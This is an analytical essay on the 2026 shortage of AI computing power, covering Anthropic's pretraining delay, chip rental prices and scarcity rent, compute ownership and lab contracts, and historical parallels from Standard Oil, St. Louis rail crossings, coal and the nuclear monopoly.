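Many people would reject a rule that accepts a 19% risk of human extinction. The rule follows from counting only the interests of people alive today and assuming that success brings extremely long lives. Under those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it if the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33%. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom found that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who also values future generations. Even among people alive today,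 the old and sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

Delay also has less obvious drawbacks. It prolongs the period in which people can misuse existing AI without more advanced systems to help defend against that misuse. A pause that comes too early can also look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. A shortage probably carries less of this risk, since nobody has to defend it as a safety policy.

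### What did Anthropic's six-week delay achieve?

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The stated purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

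Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in the preceding months. Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the model's first 14 days, and Amodei proposed that lawmakers require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

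Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much these measures would slow AI:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day wait for every new frontier model throughout takeoff | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
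| A 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later, respectively |

The first estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's other research didn't stop, so the model that starts training in January can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. Amodei expects this to make up for some of the delay, "but far from all", whereas the AI Futures estimate implies that it makes up for over 90% of the six weeks. The two may be measuring different things, since a model can be late without delaying dangerous capabilities by as much. Lifland also thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

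A waiting period does more because it interrupts the feedback loop each time a new model could start helping to build the next. Mathematician Olle Häggström still considers 14 days far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The 2–3 days measure only how much the delay slowed AI, not what Anthropic did with the six weeks. If 100 people spend those six weeks on safety, they do about 12 person-years of work. Better security is most useful if it is in place before the new weights exist, because a company can't take back stolen weights. OpenAI had followed similar reasoning in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems and kept its largest planned run on hold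 for longer.

It is harder to tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and chips on later stages of training regardless. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they might be able to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the broader assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

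### Would labs use a delay that nobody chose?

Anthropic's delay moved people into safety work, and its length depends on what they achieve, whereas a chip shortage lasts until supply catches up with demand, whatever safety tests have found. Bostrom models this difference by letting developers run imperfect safety tests before launch. In his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. A delay of fixed length can't adjust to the results in this way. Testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on what it finds.

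In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). A shortage doesn't provide that option, because no one can start it when a dangerous model appears or extend it when tests go badly.

Scarce chips also give labs little reason to do more safety work. Researchers short of compute are more likely to look for ways to use their chips more efficiently, which speeds up capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to slow down in 2026, when chips were already scarce, so the shortage alone had evidently not given them enough time to secure their systems.

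One important advantage of an unplanned delay is that it can slow all the labs at once. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that pauses alone uses up its lead and then has to choose between safety and staying in front. A shortage that also slows its rivals doesn't force that choice, though some labs will have more chips than others.

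People working on laws, treaties and security can benefit from the extra time even if the labs do nothing differently, and they can plan for a slowdown they see coming. If compute growth slows after 2028, governments would have longer to respond to each new generation of AI, but they would need to start work well before then. If a law proposed in January 2027 took as long as the AI Act, regulators could not enforce it until the spring of 2032.

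## Who gains while computing power is scarce?

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by 卜. The chip hadn't improved, and its owner had already paid for it. The extra 65 cents was scarcity rent, income that an owner receives because supply cannot expand to meet demand. Over a year it came to about $5,700 per chip.

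High prices normally attract new suppliers, who bring prices back down. But new chip factories take years to open, so the extra profits from a chip shortage can last for years.

Owners could charge the new price only for chips that weren't already under contract. A customer that had signed a three-year contract at the October price would still be paying $1.70 for a chip that now rented for $2.35, so the customer would gain from the shortage instead of the owner.

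### How much of the income goes to compute?

The production function for AI research, in which compute (K) and research labor (L) set the pace of software progress (Y), can also be used to estimate compute's share of the income. As before, α is the weight on compute, and a negative ρ means that labor is a poor substitute for compute.

Suppose markets are competitive, so that each input earns what one more unit of it would add. One more unit of compute adds

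αK^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ)

Multiplying this by K gives compute's total income, and dividing by Y gives its share. Because Y^ρ equals αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ, the result simplifies to

compute's share = αK^ρ / (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)

If α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, compute gets 50% of the income. If compute stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, ten times as much labor makes progress 2.8 times as fast and raises compute's share to 61%. A thousand times as much labor makes progress 10.4 times as fast and raises the share to 80%. Total income is then also 10.4 times as large, but the remaining 20% is split among 1,000 times as many researchers, so each earns about 0.4% of what a researcher earned before.

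The table shows the effect of 1,000 times as much labor for other values of ρ:

| ρ | Pace of progress, as a multiple of today's | Compute's share of income | Compute's total income, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 4 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 94% | 9 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 80% | 17 |
| 0 | 32 | 50% | 32 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 20% | 38 |

When ρ is below zero, hardware is a hard limit on progress and its owners' share of income grows. Anyone who expects scarce chips to slow AI research a lot should therefore also expect chip owners to receive most of what the research earns.

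The last column shows that chip owners earn the most in total when hardware is a weak constraint, because they get a smaller share of a much larger income. They benefit from scarce chips, but they would benefit even more if AI labor could do a lot with each chip.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the money AI research earns grows in line with the pace of progress, and nobody has measured whether it does. They probably understate what hardware owners would get, because the AI systems doing research run on chips too. Much of the income that the formula assigns to labor would go to the owners of those chips and to the labs that own the models.

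The assumption of competitive markets is even more doubtful. A company that controls the supply can charge more than the formula implies by selling less, and a few very large customers can push the price below what the chips add to output. The formula also treats compute as a single input with a single price, but ASML, TSMC, the memory makers, Nvidia and the cloud companies divide the money, and each one's share depends on how easily the others could replace it.

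### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. But they rent much of it out, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. These are Epoch AI's rough estimates for the five labs with the most compute:

| Lab | Compute it used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of that compute |
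|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | xAI |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that served its cloud business, and part of the rest went to uses such as recommending content. So Google DeepMind may not have had more compute to use than OpenAI, which owned almost none.

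The five labs together used less than half of the world's supply. Other companies used the rest to run open models, recommend videos or do research in fields such as biology. The leading labs can therefore keep growing in a shortage without waiting for new factories, as long as they can outbid other users for existing chips.

Labs can afford to do this because their revenue is growing fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in rental prices that year.

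Slower growth in chip supply makes outbidding matter more. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic use 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and quadruple their own compute in a year, which is about as fast as OpenAI has been growing:

| | Now | A year later, if world supply triples | A year later, if world supply grows 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labs | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 220 | 56 |
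| The two labs' share | 20% | 27% | 59% |

If the supply of compute triples, everyone outside the two labs still gets almost three times as much. If supply grows by only 36%, the two labs can grow as fast as they would have with tripled supply, but everyone else has to give up 30% of the compute they had. A slowdown in chip production would therefore concentrate compute before it slowed the leading labs. At these rates, there would be no chips left for the two labs to take from others after about 18 months, compared with more than five years if supply kept tripling.

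In practice, compute would shift to the leading labs more slowly, because long contracts cover much of the world's supply, Google and Meta wouldn't hand all of theirs to competitors, and prices would rise steeply as the labs bought out users who valued their chips more. The leading labs would probably feel the slowdown well before they had used up everyone else's supply.

### How did companies compete for compute in 2026?

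*The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that even Google couldn't give its top researchers the chips they wanted. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had moved some of the team's compute to another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. The article also reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes intervenes to move compute to projects he considers important.

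Competitors also started renting computing power to each other. Anthropic's deal to rent data centers from xAI, now part of SpaceX, started at $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the companies have since expanded the deal, and that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

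In July, Anthropic was in early talks to lease $10 billion of compute from Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*), but Meta turned it down, according to 卜. Meta had its own supply problem. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google limiting Meta's use of its Gemini models because Google didn't have enough capacity, while Meta told its staff to conserve tokens.

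#### What do smaller customers pay?

Startups used to rent chips by the hour and stop when they no longer needed them. In 2026, some cloud providers reportedly began to demand contracts lasting several years and up to 30% of the price in advance, and some wanted another company to guarantee the payments. Such commitments are risky for a startup, which may go bankrupt if it rents too much or lose its customers if it rents too little.

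Customers who can't commit for long pay much more. Data center companies often quote a yearly price per megawatt of power that the chips use. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compare these prices using company filings and analysts' estimates:

| How long the customer has to commit | Yearly price per megawatt | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts |
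| An initial period, then 90 days' notice | $22–50 million | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google |
| 3 years | Over $20 million | IREN's recent contracts |
| 5 years or more | $9.7–18.7 million | IREN with Microsoft and Nvidia |

Building a site and filling it with chips costs about $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt per year, spread over five years. Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN is within that range, at $9.7 million. A customer on a short contract pays about four times as much. Part of the difference compensates the owner for the risk that prices will fall before the next customer arrives, and part reflects different chips and signing dates. But a gap this large suggests customers with short contracts also pay most of the scarcity rent.

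Microsoft also gets better terms because lenders trust it to pay. IREN borrowed at about 7% to build for Microsoft and at 9% to build for customers with weaker credit. IREN asked Microsoft to pay about a third of the chips' cost in advance, compared with 45–55% in other recent contracts. Hyperscalers can then rent the compute out again at a profit. The bank HSBC estimates that they earn $17–18 million per megawatt per year, nearly twice what Microsoft pays IREN.

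Some startups have found ways around these terms. Y Combinator, which funds new companies, set up a chip cluster for them in July. San Francisco Compute, which rents out other owners' spare capacity, found servers in old chicken coops in rural America. The startup behind the AI assistant Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion as it ran into limits on its computing capacity, according to The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment*. These workarounds mostly help startups that already have wealthy investors.

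### Where does the profit end up?

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. About 93% of it came from data centers. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so Nvidia's profit was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue.

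Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8%. The company kept about $87 billion of the quarter's sales after spending about $29 billion on manufacturing, memory, packaging and other direct costs. Most of the money stayed with Nvidia even though TSMC's factories are harder to expand than Nvidia's design teams.

Only part of this profit is scarcity rent. Nvidia's margins were already above 70% when OECD researchers studied the market in 2025. They give Nvidia's early lead and its CUDA software, which most AI developers use to program its chips, as reasons competitors struggle to catch up. If customers had been bidding up chip prices much faster than Nvidia's costs rose, its margin should have risen noticeably. It stayed about the same, which suggests that profit doubled mainly because Nvidia sold more.

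Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Memory makers and other suppliers may be starting to take a larger share of the money. All three big memory makers had sold most of their 2026 supply by spring, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Nvidia responded to scarce supply by ordering further ahead, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Large advance orders help Nvidia get the components it needs but leave less for smaller chip designers.

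The cloud companies are also profitable, but they spend the money almost as soon as they earn it. Amazon's cloud business made about $18 billion on revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter. But *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites free cash flow, the money left after investment, of minus $42.4 billion for Amazon as a whole. If demand for AI falls before the new data centers have paid for themselves, much of today's profit could be temporary.

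Labs that ordered computing capacity early have also gained. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Zinner cites the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. Compute's share of revenue has therefore fallen during the shortage, whereas the formula predicts that it would rise when ρ is negative. But the formula assumes that everyone pays the current price, and the share could rise again as Anthropic signs new contracts at higher prices.

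### Is the shortage helping new competitors?

Nvidia's data center sales outside the hyperscalers almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. These customers include new cloud companies, industrial companies and other businesses. Their share of Nvidia's data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44%, so ownership of new Nvidia chips was becoming less concentrated.

*Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Nvidia supports the credit of new clouds and takes a share of their revenue, which gives startups access to chips they couldn't otherwise afford. By July, Nvidia had also made $36 billion of commitments to such clouds, though the clouds could stop supplying Nvidia and sell to other customers at better prices. Nvidia has an interest in supporting new clouds because the hyperscalers are its largest customers and several of them design competing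 chips. But a new cloud that depends on Nvidia for both chips and credit isn't a very independent competitor.

Many new clouds depend just as heavily on a hyperscaler. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, although CoreWeave lists it as a competitor, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). When Microsoft rents chips from a new cloud, another company owns the chips but a hyperscaler still uses them. This dependence had fallen by the first half of 2026, when CoreWeave's largest customer provided 40% of its revenue.

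Chips from other designers also weaken Nvidia's position. Anthropic plans to spend $125–150 billion on capacity that uses Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Amazon had nearly sold out of one generation of its own chips by April, and customers had already reserved a large part of a generation due in 2027. Most of the income Nvidia loses to this competition goes to companies that were already very large. Google and Amazon have mostly offered their chips through their own clouds, according to the OECD researchers, so a lab that switches away from Nvidia may become more dependent on a hyperscaler.

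Smaller companies are trying to reduce their dependence too. Some startups that used to lease all the compute they resold have begun buying chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. They gave up on renting partly because they could no longer get enough capacity to serve their customers.

SpaceX is the clearest example of a company that has gained from owning chips without having a leading model. Its AI business earned $2.56 billion in the quarter it reported in August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. But some of that money came from supplying compute to a competing lab, which could use it to move further ahead.

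### When does income become control?

Anthropic's suppliers Google and Amazon can earn a great deal from the company without deciding which models it trains or releases. Google spent about $10 billion on non-voting Anthropic shares in 2026. The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares.

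Microsoft, Google and Amazon can still influence Anthropic through contracts. Anthropic has to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years, "regardless of actual usage" (quoted in Zinner). It can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks them and doesn't fix the problem. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

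Fixed payments like these make it more expensive to slow down for safety reasons. A lab that pauses training still has to pay for its chips. It can use them to serve customers instead, but only if there is enough demand. Google has also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing and can delay some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. These commitments don't rule out a pause, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November despite them, but a lab with falling revenue might not feel able to do the same.

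The SpaceX agreements give the supplier more direct power. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The first data center that Anthropic rented from xAI holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a large amount for a lab that used a million or more at the end of 2025. During a shortage, Anthropic would struggle to replace that much compute in three months. SpaceX would lose a very large customer by canceling, but it has its own lab and could use the chips to train competing models.

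Chip owners have the most control when they also have a strong lab. Google can decide how to divide its compute between its own researchers and paying customers, and it has already limited a competitor's use of its models. In a longer shortage, it could keep more compute for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic could respond only by finding another supplier, which is hardest when everyone is short of compute.

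So far this advantage hasn't put Google clearly ahead. Google has owned more compute than anyone, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google's models trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's at long programming tasks. Google also needs compute for its older business and its cloud customers, so a smaller company that uses nearly all of its rented chips for AI can keep up.

Nvidia has the most money it could use to gain control over AI. The $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders in the quarter to October gives it no such influence, but in November it also announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. It has also signed a five-year contract to rent compute, partly for its own AI research. If Nvidia started favoring some labs when deciding who gets its chips first, its power over AI would grow much faster than its profits.

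## What did scarce inputs do to power in earlier industries?

Some owners of a scarce input have controlled an industry for decades, while others lost control within a few years. Four cases (oil transport, a river crossing, coal and enriched uranium) suggest that three conditions matter: whether users can bypass the input, how many people can withhold it, and whether the law makes its owners share it. Four cases can't prove a rule, and people remember these partly because the stakes were high, but they show how control worked, what ended it and who used the time before it ended.

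### How did Standard Oil win?

In the 1870s crude oil was plentiful in Pennsylvania, and a refinery was fairly cheap to build. Transport was the bottleneck, because only a few railroads linked the oil fields and refineries to the East Coast. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil did at most about 10% of American refining in 1870 and around 90% by the end of the decade.

The journalist Ida Tarbell believed that Rockefeller had undersold competitors to drive them out of business. *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958) found little support for this in the evidence from the antitrust case, since buying a competitor was usually cheaper than a price war. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* adds that such a price war pays only if the winner can later raise prices without attracting new competitors, which is difficult in a business that is easy to enter.

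Standard also paid less for transport, because the railroads gave it rebates, or partial refunds of their official rates. Some of the discount may have been fair, as large and regular shipments cost less to carry. But Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads were also paying Standard to police an agreement among them. To keep rates high, the railroads had agreed how much of the oil traffic each would carry, but each was tempted to cheat by secretly cutting its rates. Standard moved its own shipments away from any railroad that carried too much.

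Only a very large shipper could cancel a railroad's gain from cutting its rates. Suppose a railroad that should carry 30 of every 100 barrels cuts its rates and wins 10 more from small refiners. If 27 of its original 30 barrels belong to Standard, Standard can move 10 of them to other railroads, which brings the railroad back to 30. A refiner with only three barrels on that railroad would have too few to move.

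In return, the railroads charged other refiners more, which helped Standard buy them out and kept new ones from starting. Granitz and Klein found that Standard lost its pricing power whenever the railroads' agreement broke down. This is good evidence for their account. Standard still had the same refineries at those times, so the breakdowns should have mattered much less if it had owed its position mainly to efficient refining or price wars.

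Independent oil producers gained an alternative to the railroads in 1879, when the Tidewater company opened a pipeline across the Allegheny Mountains. Standard quickly built its own pipelines, and in 1883 the two companies agreed to divide the business, with nearly 90% going to Standard. The pipelines ended the railroads' hold on oil but left Standard stronger than before, because it now owned the transport as well.

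Standard's share of refining had fallen to roughly two-thirds by 1911, largely because drillers had found oil in Texas and other places where the company was weaker. Lawmakers also acted during this time, but slowly. Congress restricted discriminatory railroad rates in 1887, passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 and required interstate oil pipelines to serve all shippers in 1906. Even then, pipeline owners could set minimum shipments that small producers couldn't meet.

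A federal court ordered Standard Oil's dissolution in 1909. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) and called the combination an unreasonable restraint of trade. By then Standard had dominated refining for about 30 years. The breakup created 34 companies, but Standard's stockholders received shares in all of them, so Rockefeller and the other owners stayed as rich as before.

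In AI, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory most resemble the railroads. Two of them, Samsung and Hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices, and a customer as large as Nvidia could in theory enforce an agreement among all three by moving its orders. But nobody has shown that this is happening now, and a shortage raises prices without any agreement. The comparison doesn't fit TSMC, which doesn't need a customer's help to restrain its competitors.

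The minimum shipments have a closer parallel in cloud providers that demand long contracts and large advance payments. These terms exclude startups in much the same way, whether or not the providers intend it.

### Who controlled the crossings at St. Louis?

In St. Louis, the scarce input was a way across the Mississippi. Twenty-four railroads met there, but none passed through the city. About half stopped on the Illinois side, and bridges cost too much for each railroad to build its own. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) describes how some of the railroads gained control of every crossing.

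In 1889 six railroads and the financier Jay Gould set up the Terminal Railroad Association, which acquired St. Louis's only railroad bridge and the tracks leading to it. It still had to compete with a ferry company and, from 1890, with a second bridge. Congress had barred stockholders in other bridge companies from owning shares in the new one, but it later dropped this rule, and the Association also took over the second bridge. When the Rock Island railroad tried to enter the city by buying the ferry company, the Association's owners bid against it. The share price soared, and the two sides settled by making Rock Island a joint owner of the Association, which then absorbed the ferry company.

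Any railroad could use either bridge on equal terms, but trains could reach the bridges only over connecting tracks that the Association owned. As the Court put it, "none could enter, though the gate stood open", unless they accepted the Association's terms.

By the time of the lawsuit, 14 of the 24 railroads were owners, and each could veto the admission of a competitor. They had also promised to send all their traffic across the river through the Association forever. Since they controlled about a third of the country's railroad mileage, a new crossing would have struggled to find customers.

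Unlike a typical monopolist, the Association paid no dividends, set its charges to cover its costs and apparently charged outsiders the same as its owners. The Court objected that outsiders had no right to equal treatment and could lose it at any time. Some of the Association's practices also did harm. It added a charge to much of the freight that crossed the river from within about 100 miles, but exempted East St. Louis, on the Illinois side, which gave manufacturers there an advantage over those in St. Louis.

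The government asked the Court to split up the Association, but the Court preferred to keep a single system because separate yards and stations for every railroad would have wasted land and money. It ordered the owners to admit any present or future railroad as a joint owner on equal terms, and to serve railroads that didn't want to become owners at as close to the same cost as possible. It also canceled the promise of exclusive use and let a lower court settle disputes. The owners had 90 days to submit a plan. If they couldn't agree on one that satisfied the Court, it would separate the two bridge systems and the ferry.

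This remedy came more than six years after the government sued in November 1905. The U.S. Supreme Court changed the decree in 1915 to let the Association carry purely local freight, and the railroads were back before the Court in 1924. Meanwhile, the city had started building its own bridge in 1909 as a bypass, but it ran out of money for the approaches, and no train used the bridge until 1928.

#### Would open access work for compute?

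The Court was willing to accept a monopoly that acted as an impartial agent for everyone who had to use it. TSMC comes fairly close, because it makes chips for other companies and doesn't sell its own designs. Google and SpaceX are more like the 14 railroads, since each rents scarce compute to competitors while running its own AI lab. Anthropic's access to SpaceX's chips is the kind the Court distrusted, because SpaceX will soon be able to cancel it at short notice.

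A government could require large owners of compute to rent it to other labs on the same terms they give their own. This would protect a lab from a supplier that wanted to cut off a competitor, but it wouldn't relieve a shortage. The Association could usually let one more train across a bridge with little disruption to the others, but two labs can't both fully use the same chip at once.

Suppose an owner has 100 chips, and five labs, including its own, want 40 each. If the owner auctions the chips, the richest labs get them. If it gives each lab 20, no lab can carry out its plans, and smaller companies will object that they should count as labs too. The Court didn't have to choose between these rules, because equal treatment at St. Louis didn't require turning anyone away.

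Forced sharing could also prolong a shortage. In a 2004 case about telephone networks, the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can discourage companies from investing in the facilities they would have to share. If TSMC had to sell to everyone at cost, it would have little reason to build the next fab. Sharing one stage of the supply chain also might not be enough. A chip designer with guaranteed production at TSMC would still need memory and packaging, just as the railroads needed tracks to reach the bridge.

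Open access also has a drawback for AI that it didn't have for freight. It would let more companies train powerful models, including companies that take few precautions, so a government would need separate safety rules.

### Did coal give workers political power?

Workers, as well as mine owners, could stop the coal supply. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave ordinary workers unusual political power from the 1880s onward.

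Coal came from a few regions and traveled along a few railways and canals to cities and factories. Many miners, railway workers and dockers worked at the points it had to pass through. Miners typically worked in pairs underground, out of sight of their managers, and went on strike to defend this independence as well as their pay. From 1881 to 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. In 1889, strikes in Germany pushed the new Kaiser to support labor reforms. The next year, a strike by 260,000 people in England and Wales brought factories in the north close to running out of fuel. Mitchell argues that owners and politicians accepted universal suffrage and welfare programs partly because they were vulnerable to strikes.

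Oil was less vulnerable to strikes than coal. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and tankers also replaced many of the workers who had loaded and carried coal. If a strike closed one oil field, companies could send their tankers to another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid with several routes. After World War II, American planners sent scarce steel and Marshall Plan money to a Saudi pipeline, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

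Oil workers could still stop the flow of oil in some places. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut down a vital pumping station for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food.

For the oil companies, the problem was instead that too much oil would ruin their profits. Mitchell describes how they kept oil scarce by forming cartels and agreeing to delay the development of Middle Eastern fields. TSMC's caution about building fabs also limits the supply of chips, but its likely motive is fear of a slump.

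#### What do historians object to?

Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, finds a contradiction in Mitchell's book, which describes oil networks as hard to disrupt even though governments and companies could disrupt them when workers couldn't. Labban thinks the difference lay in politics, not in the fuel, and that Mitchell leaves out the parties, newspapers and shared ideas that had united workers. Labban also accuses Mitchell of choosing examples selectively, such as by ignoring the Mexican oil strikes that led to nationalization in 1938. The 2009 article is less open to these criticisms. It mentions the Mexican strike of 1937 and says that the miners' power came "not just" from their organizations and alliances, which implies that these mattered too.

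The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz criticizes Mitchell's argument more broadly in a 2024 book, *More and More and More*. According to Dunlap (2025), Fressoz argues that Mitchell compares coal and oil at different stages of their history and overlooks the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. Fressoz writes that miners lost to "the army, redundancies and foreign coal", not to oil.

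Pirani (2025) stresses another of Fressoz's points, that the world never replaced coal with oil but burned more of both. China now burns about 15 times as much coal as Britain did at its 19th-century peak. Fressoz reasons that a switch from coal to oil can't have weakened the labor movement if it never happened. That conclusion is too strong, because strikers' bargaining power depends on how much their own country needs their coal. Western Europe could come to need coal less even while global consumption rose.

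British history supports Fressoz on the timing. In 1974, long after oil had become cheap and plentiful, a British government called an early election during a miners' strike and lost. Margaret Thatcher's government built up large coal stocks before the strike of 1984–85, which the miners lost after almost a year. In this case the delay helped the government, which used the time to prepare.

Coal also didn't lead to democracy everywhere. Victor Seow's history of Fushun, a giant mine in Manchuria, describes successive authoritarian regimes that ran on coal. In *Coal mining, resource anxieties, and regimes of governance*, a roundtable on the book, Spiro (2024) counts 26 major strikes there between 1914 and 1930. But the mine's Japanese managers kept workers under close surveillance, and successful strikes were isolated and lasted three days at most.

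Vettese (2022), in *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4*, defends Mitchell's book, crediting it with turning energy history from a dry specialty into a lively field and praising its attention to unequal power. The criticism also leaves intact a narrower version of Mitchell's argument, that workers gain power from a scarce input if many of them can stop its supply, they are organized, the state can't easily suppress them, and their customers have neither stocks nor another supplier.

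AI hardware meets few of these conditions. Data centers don't use up their chips the way power stations use up coal. If deliveries of new chips stopped for a month while the world's stock was tripling every year, the stock would end up about 9% smaller than planned, and existing AI systems would keep running. A cut in electricity would stop them at once, but many data centers can generate their own power. Local residents can hold up a single site, as they helped do in New Mexico, but developers can build elsewhere, much as oil companies could redirect their tankers.

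Chip engineers and AI researchers would be much harder to replace. But they are few compared with the coal miners, and AI may soon do much of the researchers' work.

### What did the nuclear monopoly achieve?

In 1945 only the United States could make nuclear weapons. The hardest part was producing the explosive material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains just 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. To reach that level, the US had built plants in Tennessee that employed tens of thousands of people.

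General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime program, also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it took only four. It used poorer ore from mines in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and a design obtained by spies. The bomb it tested in August 1949 used plutonium, which a reactor can make from unenriched uranium. No company would have paid what this workaround cost, but Stalin's government considered it essential to its survival.

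The atomic monopoly gave the US less control than one might expect. The US had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and roughly 50 in mid-1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin anyway.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. The US would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. A United Nations commission approved the plan in December, ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb throughout the negotiations.

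Later controls were more modest and lasted longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and barred its other members from acquiring them. After India's first test in 1974, supplier countries began to coordinate limits on their nuclear exports.

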